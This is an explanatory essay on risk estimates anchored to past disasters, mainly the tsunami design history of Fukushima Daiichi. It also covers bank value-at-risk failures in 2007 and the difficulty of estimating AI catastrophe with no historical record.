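# Anchoring catastrophic risk estimates to the historical record: tsunami design, value at risk and AI

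## What does it mean to anchor a risk estimate to the historical record?

Anchoring a risk estimate to the historical record means using past disasters to judge how bad future ones could be or how often they might happen. Engineers and bankers both do this, and the method has failed in both fields. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, engineers first prepared for a tsunami 3.1 m high and raised the figure to 5.7 m in 2002. On 11 March 2011 the sea flooded parts of the site to about 15.5 m, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). At the Swiss bank UBS, risk managers calculated a daily loss that trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The bank's losses exceeded it 16 times in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) in the trade publication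 Risk.net.

### How often, and how bad

A risk estimate joins two numbers: how often something happens, and how much harm it does when it happens. Insurers have a standard way to write this down, the compound Poisson process, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic losses from AI, start from it:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of harmful events up to then, and Z_i is the loss from the ith event. If events arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss is E[Z], the expected loss per year is λ times E[Z]. If a warehouse burns down once every twenty years on average and each fire costs $2 million, the expected fire loss is $100,000 a year.

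An insurer with thousands of warehouses on its books can estimate both frequency and severity from past losses. People usually rely on past data for rare events too, but there is far less of it. The frequency estimate may rest on two or three events, and the severity estimate on the worst of them. An error in severity can then outweigh anything gained by estimating frequency carefully. Nassim Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), compares an ordinary plane crash, which kills a few hundred people, with an imaginary one that kills everybody who ever flew. Safety engineers manage ordinary crashes by making them rarer, but Taleb argues that for the imaginary crash, frequency hardly matters compared with size. He is right that the large mistakes are in estimates of severity. But his argument goes too far as a rule for spending money, because a planner with a budget still has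 to consider which disasters are likelier.

The *historical window* is the stretch of past time whose data go into a risk estimate. UBS used five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, another Risk.net article. A *catalogue* is a list of past events with their dates and sizes. Seismologists used one for Japan's official hazard map, dividing the north-east of the country into five zones and taking each zone's probabilities from historical data. The window can be much shorter than the known history. The tsunami that most researchers considered the largest in north-east Japan before 2011 struck in 869, so a window that starts with modern record-keeping leaves it out.

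The *design basis* is the most severe event that a plant is built and licensed to withstand. In the permits for Fukushima Daiichi, issued from 1966 to 1972, the design tsunami was the 3.1 m wave.

The *return period* is the average time between events of at least a given size. By 2001 geologists had signs that very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years, or roughly a 0.1% chance in any given year. The term is easy to misread, because a "1,000-year wave" can come next year, and a plant that runs for forty years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one.

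The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of the range of possible outcomes. Taleb reports that in 46 years of silver prices, a single observation accounted for 94% of the kurtosis, a statistic that reflects the weight of extreme moves. If the prices had followed the bell curve, the share would have been around 1%.

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Bankers call each such day an *exception*.

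### Recorded, possible, prepared for

Much of the confusion about worst cases comes from mixing up the largest event on record, the largest event that could happen, and the largest event somebody has decided to prepare for.

Earthquakes show how widely the largest event on record, the largest possible and the largest prepared for can differ. The largest earthquake on record is the magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile in 1960, but the record for a single area may be much lower. Staff of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, told the National Research Council committee that they had no record of even a magnitude 8 earthquake off the coast of Fukushima. Nobody knows how large an earthquake can be. The maximum may well exceed 9.5, and after the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 several seismologists argued in print that magnitude 9 could occur at any subduction zone, where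 one tectonic plate slides beneath another, as happens off Japan. The largest earthquake prepared for was smaller than either. The official hazard map of 2005 put the maximum off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture of Miyagi at between 7.7 and 8.0, whereas the earthquake of 2011 measured 9.0.

In banking, the largest possible loss is sometimes easy to state. An investor who owns a bond outright can lose no more than its price. But that loss is so much larger than an ordinary day's loss that no trading desk plans around it. Desks usually plan around a number based on recent prices.

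Only the level of preparation is a choice, and it can be sensible to prepare for less than the possible maximum. Suppose a town builds its levee to the height of the worst flood on record because a higher one would cost too much. Voters may criticise that decision, but the town knows that the river can top the levee, so it has reason to keep pumps and an evacuation plan. A town that builds the same levee because it believes no higher flood can come sees no reason to keep either.

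### The Lucretius problem

Taleb calls the second town's mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who, according to Taleb, wrote that the fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is only as tall as the tallest he has seen. In a passage of *Antifragile* (2012), reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Lucretius Problem*, Taleb describes risk managers who take the worst recession, war or interest-rate move of the past as an exact estimate of the worst to come. They overlook that this event, when it happened, was itself worse than anything before it.

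The poet's own lines are milder. In the sixth book of *De Rerum Natura*, which William Ellery Leonard translated in 1916, Lucretius is explaining the eruptions of Etna when an imagined listener exclaims at the size of the fire. Lucretius answers that a river seems huge to a man who has never seen a larger one, and so does a tree or a human being. People call the biggest thing of each kind they have met "huge", though all of these, even together with sky, land and sea, are nothing beside the whole universe. The passage mentions no fool, and its only mountain is Etna. Lucretius is describing how large things *seem*, while Taleb made a claim about what people think *possible*. Taleb's claim is stronger and needs its own evidence, since a planner who builds to the past maximum may think a larger event possible but lack the money to prepare for it.

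The arithmetic behind Taleb's point doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose that the highest waves at some place in different years are independent, and that whatever produces the waves does not change. Then the worst of n past years and m future years is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that the future holds a new record is m/(n + m). With fifty years of data and a plant that will run for fifty more, that chance is one half. With four hundred years of data and a forty-year plant, it is one in eleven. This holds whatever the shape of the tail. The tail affects how far the new record exceeds the old one. In his levee example, Taleb notes that this margin is much larger when tails are thick, meaning that extreme events are common and large enough to dominate the total.

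Taleb uses Fukushima as an example of the problem, a plant built for the worst past earthquake by people who did not imagine much worse, but its design history is more complicated. For the original permits, TEPCO used the tsunami that crossed the Pacific after the 1960 Chilean earthquake and left out the local tsunami of 869. The 5.7 m figure came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. Its users simulated variations of the earthquake faults behind past tsunamis until the computed waves exceeded every recorded height. An estimate can therefore go beyond the historical record and still be anchored to it, if past events determine where the calculation starts and how far it can go from there. This looser sense of anchoring covers more real cases than the strict one, in which the past maximum is taken as the worst case.

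Psychologists use "anchoring" for a different effect, in which an irrelevant number, such as the result of spinning a wheel, pulls people's guesses towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this effect famous in the 1970s. The remedy is to ignore the number, but a record of past tsunamis is relevant to future ones, and an engineer who ignored it would make worse estimates.

### The case for using records

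One good reason to begin with past data is that outsiders can check the result. As FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* explains, banks compare each day's loss with the VaR of the previous day's positions and count the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that uses the 95% level should see about three exceptions. In the third quarter of 2007, Lehman Brothers reported three and Bear Stearns ten. At the 99% level a bank should see fewer than one, but Credit Suisse reported seven and UBS 16. Those were UBS's first exceptions since 1998, though a correct 99% figure would have produced about twenty in the eight-plus years before. The bank's VaR had been too high in the calm years before it proved too low in the crisis, and anyone could have seen the earlier error from the published counts.

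However, Lehman had a perfect score on this check that quarter and went bankrupt a year later. Counting exceptions at the 95% level tests the estimate of losses on a one-in-twenty day, but not on far worse days.

Records are also hard to manipulate. A closing price or a high-water mark is usually recorded before anyone has a stake in the estimate, whereas the writer of a hypothetical scenario can choose comfortable or alarming assumptions. But whoever chooses which years of the record to use can still change the estimate a great deal.

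For common events, the method is often accurate. Carpenter and colleagues take drug safety as their example. Doctors worry that a new medicine will damage the liver, but they already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and trials produce enough cases for ordinary statistics to work. The only unknown is the probability of damage given the drug and the dose. Taleb estimates that about 30 observations are enough to measure an average to a given precision when outcomes follow the bell curve, but that the same precision takes around a hundred billion when they follow the lopsided pattern in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land.

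Sometimes people also relied on the historical record because they had nothing better. When TEPCO planned its first reactors in the 1960s, geologists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics, and knowledge of large earthquakes and tsunamis came from historical records. Engineers had no theory from which to derive a maximum wave height.

### Why AI is the hardest case

Engineers had a short catalogue of past tsunamis, and bankers had prices for every trading day. AI has caused recorded harm, but no loss on the catastrophic scale that worries researchers, so they have no recorded catastrophe to extrapolate from.

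Carpenter and colleagues think that analysts of the most advanced AI systems cannot list all the possible catastrophes, let alone give their odds. This is worse than what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which the possible events are known but the odds are not. The paper's model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. A drug regulator can work almost wholly with the first group, while an analyst of AI catastrophe has only the other two. Taleb's Lucretius problem, in which managers expect nothing bigger than the past, also takes a broader form with AI, where the risk is that analysts expect nothing different from the past. Analysts also cannot assume an unchanging process, as the m/(n + m) rule requires, because AI systems keep changing and the worst possible harm may grow with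 them.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and a fact in the same paper weakens it somewhat. Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count drug harms. Part of the gap in the AI record may exist because the equivalent tools and systems for AI are unfinished. Better reporting would help with the smaller harms, but it cannot provide data on a catastrophe that has not happened, and regulators and insurers want an estimate before one does.

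## How did the tsunami design for Fukushima Daiichi leave out the 2011 wave?

TEPCO's official figure for the largest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi never rose above 6.1 m. But in 2008 the company calculated a flood of up to 15.7 m at the site, about as high as the 2011 flood. The method used for the official figure placed large earthquakes only where one of that kind had already been recorded. To get the higher figure, engineers assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. TEPCO's managers kept the official figure and asked for more research, which was still under way on 11 March 2011.

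TEPCO measured all these heights from a reference level at the nearby port of Onahama, which lies 0.727 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The inundation height, the level that the water reaches on land, can be several metres higher than the wave at the shore, because moving water piles up against slopes and buildings. The National Research Council committee collected the estimates below from TEPCO.

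| Date | Basis | Height at the shore (m) | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.122 | Used it as the design basis in the permits |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) method | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture disaster plan | about 5.0 | Nothing further |
| 2007 | Ibaraki Prefecture disaster plan | 4.7 | Nothing further |
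| 2008 | Trial calculation: magnitude 8.2 earthquake on the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2 (inundation 13.7–15.7) | Asked for more study |
| 2008 | Trial calculation: model of the 869 Jogan tsunami | 8.7–9.2 | Asked for more study and surveyed deposits |
| 2009 | JSCE method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps again |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | about 13 (inundation up to about 15.5) | |

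The millimetres in the permit figure don't matter for a wave several metres high. The tsunami made direct measurement at the plant impossible, so TEPCO calculated the 2011 height at the shore from the flood levels, according to its interim *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* of December 2011. Flood levels around Units 1 to 4 ranged from 11.5 to 15.5 m, with signs of 16 or 17 m in a few places to the south-west.

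### One wave from Chile

When TEPCO applied for its permits, Japan had no guideline for setting a design tsunami, and planners ordinarily used the highest level on record. They also used the 1960 wave to design the tsunami walls along Japan's eastern coast.

The design also relied on the height of the site. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 m, almost 7 m above the 3.1 m design wave, and Units 5 and 6 stood at 13 m. TEPCO had excavated the site to a level that made it easier to bring in equipment by sea. After the accident, there was much discussion of why the regulator had allowed this, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*.

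The emergency diesel generators for Units 1 to 5 were in basements at only 2 m, and the openings near ground level in the buildings above were not watertight. A wave that stopped short of the 10 m ground could flood the pumps on the seafront but would leave the generators dry. A wave that came over the ground would run down through doorways, air intakes and hatches into the basements. The damage would therefore rise sharply between a 9 m flood and a 12 m flood, because the higher one could take out the plant's backup power all at once.

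### The 2002 method, step by step

By the 1990s a national guideline told designers to consider tsunamis, but it did not tell them how to calculate one. In February 2002 a subcommittee of scientists and engineers proposed a standard procedure in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002), and Japanese plant operators adopted it. An engineer who applies it to a plant on the Pacific coast works through these steps:

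1. Search the catalogues and old documents for tsunamis that affected the site, and drop any whose recorded heights are too unreliable. Heights from before 1896 need particular care, because researchers have reconstructed them from old writings.
2. Build a fault model for each important tsunami. The model is a tilted rectangle in the Earth's crust that slips by the same amount everywhere, and nine numbers describe it: two for its position, and one each for its length, width, depth, compass direction, tilt, amount of slip and direction of slip.
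3. Simulate the wave that this fault would raise and compare it with the recorded heights. Adjust the model until the two agree well enough.
4. Draw up a standard fault model for each region of the sea, with a magnitude at least as large as that of the biggest historical earthquake there.
5. Vary the position, depth, direction and tilt of the standard model, and the direction of its slip, within reasonable limits, and simulate the wave each time. JSCE calls this a parametric study.
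6. Keep the case that raises the water highest at the plant, and add the average high tide.
7. Check that the result exceeds every historical tsunami at the site, and that the simulated waves together exceed every recorded height along the coast nearby.

The comparison in the third step uses two indexes devised by the seismologist Isamu Aida. If R_i is the recorded height at place i and H_i the calculated one, then

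$$K_i = \frac{R_i}{H_i}, \qquad \log K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log K_i, \qquad \log \kappa = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\log K_i)^2 - (\log K)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

K is the average ratio of recorded to calculated heights, and κ measures how widely the ratios scatter. JSCE accepts a model when K lies between 0.95 and 1.05 and κ is below 1.45. The strict limit on K keeps accepted models close to right on average, but the limit on κ is loose. With κ at 1.45, a model that gives 10 m would often be wrong by 3 or 4 m at a particular beach. That is one reason for the parametric study, which tries many versions of each earthquake and keeps the worst.

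The method was an improvement on the permits. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers found that the method's design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones, and at Fukushima Daiichi the new figure of 5.7 m was 1.8 times the permit's. The new figure was also higher than the prefectures' 2007 estimates, and TEPCO took no further measures in response to them.

### What the margin did not cover

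All of that margin came from varying the location and tilt of earthquakes of known size. The method based each region's magnitude on the largest earthquake in its history, and the subcommittee said that it accounted for uncertainty about magnitude only indirectly, through the parametric study. On coasts where earthquakes recur along a plate boundary, it assumed that the largest one in each region "would have already occurred", which is the Lucretius problem applied to earthquakes rather than waves.

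The society's appendix lists eight source regions for the Japan Trench and the southern end of the neighbouring Kurile Trench, with the largest earthquake in each. The oldest of these earthquakes dates from 1677, and the largest, from 1933, has a magnitude of 8.6. The list omits the tsunami of 869, so the historical record it used for this coast covered about 325 years.

The entry for the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima shows how the sizes work. Magnitude follows from the seismic moment M₀, which is the stiffness of the rock μ multiplied by the length L, width W and slip D of the fault:

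$$M_0 = \mu L W D, \qquad \log_{10} M_0 = 1.5\,M_w + 9.1$$

The model fault for the 1938 earthquake is 100 km long and 60 km wide and slips 2.3 m. With a stiffness of 5 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, its moment is 6.9 × 10²⁰ newton-metres, which gives a magnitude of 7.8. Most estimates of the 2011 earthquake's moment are around 4 × 10²² newton-metres, nearly sixty times as much. No change to the 1938 fault's tilt could make up that difference. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu call the magnitude of the region's design earthquake "grossly underestimated".

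For the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, the society told engineers to model larger earthquakes by trying different combinations of neighbouring fault segments, as if several had broken together. Its table of parameters for the Japan Trench, off Fukushima, leaves that option out. The longest fault in that table was 210 km, whereas the 2011 rupture ran for about 500 km.

JSCE also allowed engineers to confine each type of earthquake to the parts of the trench where the historical evidence put it. Some of the most dangerous events on the list are *tsunami earthquakes*, in which the fault slips slowly near the trench and raises a much larger wave than the shaking would suggest. Japan's record had one off the Sanriku coast in 1896, north of Fukushima, and another off the Boso peninsula in 1677, to the south. Under JSCE's rule, neither source could be moved to the trench off Fukushima.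 According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, no tsunami had ever started on that stretch, so no source model existed for it. Doubling the height of every wave on the list would not account for an earthquake that was missing from it.

### An earthquake anywhere along the trench

Five months after JSCE published its method, a government body disagreed with its treatment of the trench. On 31 July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which coordinates Japan's official earthquake forecasts, concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from Sanriku to Boso, including the part off Fukushima.

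JSCE's own list already included earthquakes as large as the conclusion required, with magnitudes of 8.3 for 1896 and 8.2 for 1677. The two bodies disagreed about where such earthquakes could happen. JSCE expected them only on the stretches where they had happened before, while the Headquarters thought they could happen anywhere along the trench. In favour of the Headquarters' view, a few centuries is too short for every stretch to have had one, so a gap in the record is weak evidence of safety. In favour of JSCE's view, particular types of earthquake do seem to occur more often in particular places. Neither side could settle the matter from the catalogue, because they disagreed about how to interpret it.

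TEPCO did not calculate what the Headquarters' view would mean for its plants until 2008. Meanwhile, JSCE took up the question in a probabilistic study that it began in 2003, and TEPCO tried the method on the Fukushima sites in a 2006 conference paper. Later that year the government revised its seismic guide, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies to recheck their existing plants. The recheck had to include tsunamis that were very unlikely but could reasonably occur during a plant's lifetime.

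Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, traces what happened next using testimony and investigators' records made public in later court cases. By about December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineering group had decided to adopt the Headquarters' view for the recheck. In the spring of 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 m on that basis. The engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

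The calculated flood height of 15.7 m is close to the 15.5 m reached in 2011, but that is partly luck. At the shore the calculated wave was at most 10.2 m, against about 13 m in 2011, and the calculation assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, which has only about a sixteenth of the moment of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that occurred. TEPCO has correctly pointed out that the 2011 earthquake was neither the one the Headquarters had described nor a repeat of the Jogan earthquake. This is only a partial excuse, because the engineers could find that the sea could flood the site without foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. They only had to assume that an earthquake of a familiar size could happen where none that large was known. In its final report of June 2012, TEPCO said its employees "could not possibly have imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami. That is at least arguable for an earthquake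 of that size, but TEPCO's engineers had already calculated a flood of about that height.

### The meeting of 31 July 2008

Two managers above the civil engineers did not share their view of the result. Kazuhiko Yamashita later told prosecutors that he had felt strong discomfort with the 15.7 m figure and had thought measures against such a water level would be unrealistic. Masao Yoshida, who then headed the nuclear asset management department and was running Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck, told government investigators that academics could call such an earthquake possible, but that this did not make it a basis for design.

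On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, decided that TEPCO would ask JSCE to study the Headquarters' conclusion and would keep its existing design height until it had an answer. Makoto Takao, who managed the civil engineering survey group, testified that he had not expected the decision and "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto knew of no technical material that could overturn the Headquarters' view, so he expected the research to confirm that a large tsunami was possible. He assumed that TEPCO would build some defence in the end. Toshiaki Sakai, another manager, saw the decision as a way to gain time.

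These witnesses were describing their superiors' decisions after a disaster, so they had reasons to remember their doubts as clearer than they were. But the engineers also acted on their view before the accident. Okuyama reports that in 2009 the survey group proposed a team from several departments to plan tsunami measures, and the company rejected that too.

JSCE was a natural choice for a technical question, and it knew this one well. But when Muto sent it the question, his engineers Sakai and Takao had already reached their own answer, and both had worked on JSCE's method. They are listed among the members and secretaries of the subcommittee that wrote it in 2002, as is Kenji Satake, the seismologist whose model of the 869 tsunami TEPCO used for its other trial calculation.

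### TEPCO's three reasons

TEPCO staff gave the National Research Council committee three reasons why the company had not acted immediately on the 2008 figures. There was no record of an earthquake as large as magnitude 8 off Fukushima. Neither JSCE nor the government agencies believed there was a large tsunami source there. And nobody had determined the source of the Jogan tsunami, so geologists needed to survey more of its deposits.

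TEPCO was right that there was no record of such an earthquake, but this did not answer the Headquarters, whose conclusion was about places along the trench where one had not yet happened.

The appeal to official opinion was partly right, because official opinion was divided. The Headquarters, itself a government body, had said the opposite in 2002. A January 2006 report by the government's Central Disaster Prevention Council planned for earthquakes known to have repeated and did not adopt the Headquarters' view of the area off Fukushima. TEPCO followed the Council's position, which required no new defences.

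TEPCO's best argument was the uncertainty over the Jogan tsunami. Satake's own 2009 paper concluded that more surveys were needed to determine its source. TEPCO searched the coast for tsunami deposits between November 2009 and March 2010. It found them in the north of Fukushima Prefecture, at heights of 0.5 to 4 m, but not in the south, so the size and position of the source remained uncertain. Still, the lowest height TEPCO had calculated from the model was 8.7 m, and further research would have had to lower that estimate by 3 m to justify the existing design. A 9 m wave might not have reached the reactor buildings, but it would have swamped the seawater pumps that carry heat away from the reactors.

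TEPCO made its request to JSCE in June 2009, nearly a year after the meeting. Its staff told the committee that the review would take about three years, with a new method due in 2013. Each operator would then have needed more time to apply the method and build anything. Meanwhile, TEPCO ran the accepted 2002 method again with newer seabed maps and tide data. The estimate rose by 0.4 m to 6.1 m, and the company raised its pumps to match. It put off acting on a much larger correction from outside that method until the research was done.

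After a magnitude 6.6 earthquake disrupted its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the other side of the country in July 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped the plant's operators in 2011. The National Research Council committee, writing before most of the testimony came out, found it "puzzling" that a company so willing to act on earthquakes showed no urgency after the 2008 calculations. One explanation is that TEPCO had experienced the Kashiwazaki earthquake but knew of the 15.7 m tsunami only from a computer calculation. The managers' statements fit this reading, though cost and the difficulty of building in the harbour may have mattered as much. Ōyama (2014), who compared Fukushima Daiichi with other plants that the tsunami struck, concludes that the primary factor was TEPCO's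 failure, for management reasons, to take effective measures even though it had a calculation of a tsunami above 10 m.

### Four days before

On 7 March 2011 TEPCO gave NISA a three-page paper on tsunami risk at the plant. The Associated Press obtained the paper through a public records request, and Kageyama (2012) describes it in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*. One of its three diagrams showed TEPCO's maximum tsunami height under the JSCE method. The other two showed more recent academic projections, which suggested that a tsunami of up to 10 m was possible. TEPCO promised to review tsunami preparations at all its plants by mid-April and to produce a new assessment for Fukushima by October.

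Masaru Kobayashi, who ran the agency's earthquake safety section, had asked for the meeting, which lasted 30 or 40 minutes, after hearing about research on the Jogan tsunami. He said he saw the estimates for the first time that day and told TEPCO to respond quickly if they were right. A TEPCO spokeswoman pointed out that the government had ordered no immediate action and that none of the findings were conclusive. Kobayashi's surprise is a little odd, because according to TEPCO's timeline the agency received an explanation of the Jogan research in 2009. In June of that year, an expert had also complained to a government panel that it was ignoring the Jogan tsunami. Either the warnings did not reach the right section of the agency or nobody there treated them as urgent.

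### Why Onagawa stayed dry

The Onagawa plant, owned by a different company, Tohoku Electric, was 80 km from the epicentre, compared with 150 km for Fukushima Daiichi. The waves at both plants were about 13 m high, but Onagawa's reactor buildings stood on ground at 14.8 m, and the water did not reach them over the surface. The earthquake reduced the margin by lowering the coast near the plant by more than a metre. The American Nuclear Society gives the ground level as 13.8 m, which presumably allows for this.

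Water flooded a basement in Onagawa's Unit 2 reactor building and submerged cooling pumps, which stopped two of the emergency generators. Three generators kept running. The height of the ground helped protect the plant, but it was also lucky that one of the five outside power lines survived the earthquake.

It is less clear how Tohoku Electric chose 14.8 m. The National Research Council committee credits the plant's good design for earthquakes and tsunamis but doesn't explain how the company chose the height. A popular account, often repeated in Japan since the accident, credits Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president of the company, who insisted on high ground with the tsunami of 869 in mind. If the story is right, Onagawa's builders used a longer historical record than TEPCO's did because one influential man remembered an event that others left out. But the story may have been simplified in hindsight.

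The design method seems to explain part of the difference between Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi. The American Nuclear Society lists a design tsunami of 13.6 m for Onagawa and 5.7 m for Fukushima Daiichi. It labels both as permit levels, but the 5.7 m came from the 2002 method, so the 13.6 m probably did too. If so, the method's figure was slightly above the actual wave at Onagawa and 7 m too low at Fukushima Daiichi. The shape of the coast accounts for some of this, but Onagawa is also much nearer to the sources of the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis, two of the largest on JSCE's list. A method based on past events works best for plants near places that have already had a disaster.

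### Cheaper measures

To keep out the 10 m wave of the 2008 calculations, TEPCO might have had to raise the existing seawall, build a new one in front of the harbour or rearrange the seawater intakes. The National Research Council committee listed less disruptive options. TEPCO could have moved the seawater pumps out of reach of a flood or put spare equipment on higher ground at the site. It could also have raised the generators, batteries and electrical switching equipment, or sealed the entrances to the buildings that housed them. None of these options required agreement on the exact height of the wave, which the research was meant to settle.

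The committee said that such measures might not have been enough to protect the plant in 2011, but that they might have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power to the most important instruments and cooling systems.

One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the flood with its switching panel, and it supplied enough power to bring Units 5 and 6 to a safe shutdown. This suggests that a single protected power source could have made a large difference elsewhere. But Units 5 and 6 stood 3 m higher than Units 1 to 4, and the water around them was less than 1.5 m deep. They had also been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, so their fuel gave off less heat. According to TEPCO, so much of the switching equipment at the lower units was wet that there was almost nothing to connect a power truck to. Raising the generators without also raising the switching equipment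 would have achieved little.

The committee's main lesson was that operators and regulators must "actively seek out and act on new information about hazards", and do so in good time when the information substantially changes the risk. TEPCO did seek out information, since its engineers requested and got the 2008 calculation. The lesson is less clear about when information is firm enough to act on. Muto could have replied that an estimate with an unconfirmed source had not yet changed the risk, only raised a question about it. A stricter rule would require operators to take cheap precautions while the question is open and let them delay only the expensive ones until it is answered.

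## Was a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku foreseeable?

Before 2011, a seismologist could have worked out from the speed of the plates that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible off Tohoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island. A few had published such calculations, though none could have said when the earthquake would come. Most specialists who had estimated the largest possible earthquake off this coast put it at magnitude 8.5 or lower, and the official maps gave even lower magnitudes.

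### Five zones off the coast

TEPCO set aside the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's 2002 warning about the trench. The same body produced the national hazard map. *Tohoku earthquake: A surprise?* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) puts the official maximum magnitude for Tohoku at around 7.7, with a range of 6.8 to 8.2 for the separate zones. The mapmakers treated the five zones separately and did not consider a rupture that ran from one into the next.

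Many seismologists accepted the theory behind this, the *characteristic earthquake* model. In this model, each segment of a fault breaks by itself, in earthquakes of about the same size and at fairly regular intervals. The model seemed to work off Miyagi, where large earthquakes had recurred about every 40 years. The 2009 edition of the map gave a 30 to 40% chance of a rupture within ten years in the region where the 2011 earthquake struck, and 60 to 70% within twenty. The mapmakers therefore expected an earthquake there soon, but of about magnitude 7.7.

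The boundaries between segments matter so much because size grows very fast with length. Kagan and Jackson found that the length, width and slip of a rupture all grow in proportion to one another, so the seismic moment grows with the cube of the length. In their scaling a magnitude 7 earthquake breaks about 60 km of fault, which gives

$$M_0(L) \approx 10^{19.5}\left(\frac{L}{60\ \text{km}}\right)^3$$

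in newton-metres. A segment 100 km long can then produce a magnitude of about 7.4. If five such segments break together, the magnitude is about 8.8, and the earthquake releases 25 times as much moment as the five would release one at a time. A mapmaker who rules out joint ruptures has therefore ruled out the giant earthquakes too, however carefully he studies each segment.

Older measurements also made the largest earthquakes look smaller than they were. For decades seismologists calculated magnitude from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. A giant rupture lasts for minutes and puts much of its extra energy into slower waves, so the surface-wave scale levels off at around magnitude 8. The seismologist Hiroo Kanamori applied the scale to the 2011 earthquake and got 8.2. The moment magnitude scale, introduced in the late 1970s, does not level off, but according to the National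 Research Council committee the makers of the 2005 map did not use it to predict future hazards. This probably did less harm than the segments, because instruments had recorded no earlier magnitude 9 off Tohoku that the old scale could have underestimated.

### Sand under the Sendai plain

The best local evidence for something larger was buried sand. A court chronicle describes the Jogan earthquake of 869 and how the sea then flooded the plain around Sendai, reached a castle town and drowned about a thousand people. Geologists who dug trenches there found three layers of sea sand, 2 to 15 cm thick, between layers of black marsh mud. The sand layers contained the remains of saltwater algae and became thinner and finer inland, as they would if a wave had carried the sand. The geologists traced the youngest layer more than 4.5 km from the shore, although no tsunami in a century of scientific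 observation had gone beyond 2 km.

The youngest layer lies just under volcanic ash from an eruption between about 870 and 934, which fits the chronicle's date of 869. Radiocarbon dates put the other two at roughly 140 BC to AD 150 and 910 to 670 BC. The geologists used these dates to estimate in 2001 that such tsunamis occurred 800 to 1,100 years apart. Because more than 1,100 years had passed since 869, they concluded that another large tsunami was quite likely.

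They did not conclude that a magnitude 9 earthquake was coming. They needed an earthquake of only magnitude 8.3 to reproduce the flooding on a computer, with less than a tenth of the seismic moment of the 2011 earthquake, and they placed the fault in the crust above the plate boundary. The sand gave a good idea of how far the sea could come but not of the earthquake behind it, and the reach of the flood was more useful to anyone protecting a coast. The Geological Survey of Japan, part of the national research institute AIST, found that the 2011 flood in Sendai and nearby Ishinomaki covered most of the area it had estimated for the Jogan tsunami.

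Extending the result south to Fukushima Daiichi was harder. In a 2010 conference abstract, *Holocene Tsunami deposits along the Pacific coast, northeast Japan*, Imaizumi, Miyauchi and colleagues reported Jogan deposits on the Joban coast, which runs south through Fukushima Prefecture. But TEPCO's own survey found none in the south of the prefecture. Several years after the disaster, researchers were still unsure how far north and south the deposit extended.

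Not all the experts thought this uncertainty justified waiting. In its paper of 7 March 2011, TEPCO cited 2010 research from AIST as evidence that a reassessment would need two or three more years. The researcher, Yuichi Namegaya, later told Kageyama that the extent of the risk needed more study but the danger had been clear even before his work.

### Sumatra and the other subduction zones

In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori proposed that the largest earthquake a subduction zone can produce depends on the age of the sinking plate and the speed at which the plates converge. Young, fast plates should produce the largest earthquakes. Because the plate off Tohoku is old, they estimated a maximum magnitude there of 8.2 to 8.35. They had calibrated the theory on earthquakes from the same few decades as the short local record, so it was less independent of that record than a physical theory might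 seem.

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 ruptured the plate boundary off Sumatra, where the plate is also old. Seth Stein and Emile Okal, in 2007, and Robert McCaffrey, in 2008, drew the lesson that zones without a giant earthquake on record might simply not have had one in the short time that people had been measuring. Goldfinger and colleagues (2013) similarly concluded that most previous estimates of maximum earthquake size on subduction boundaries "should be considered suspect".

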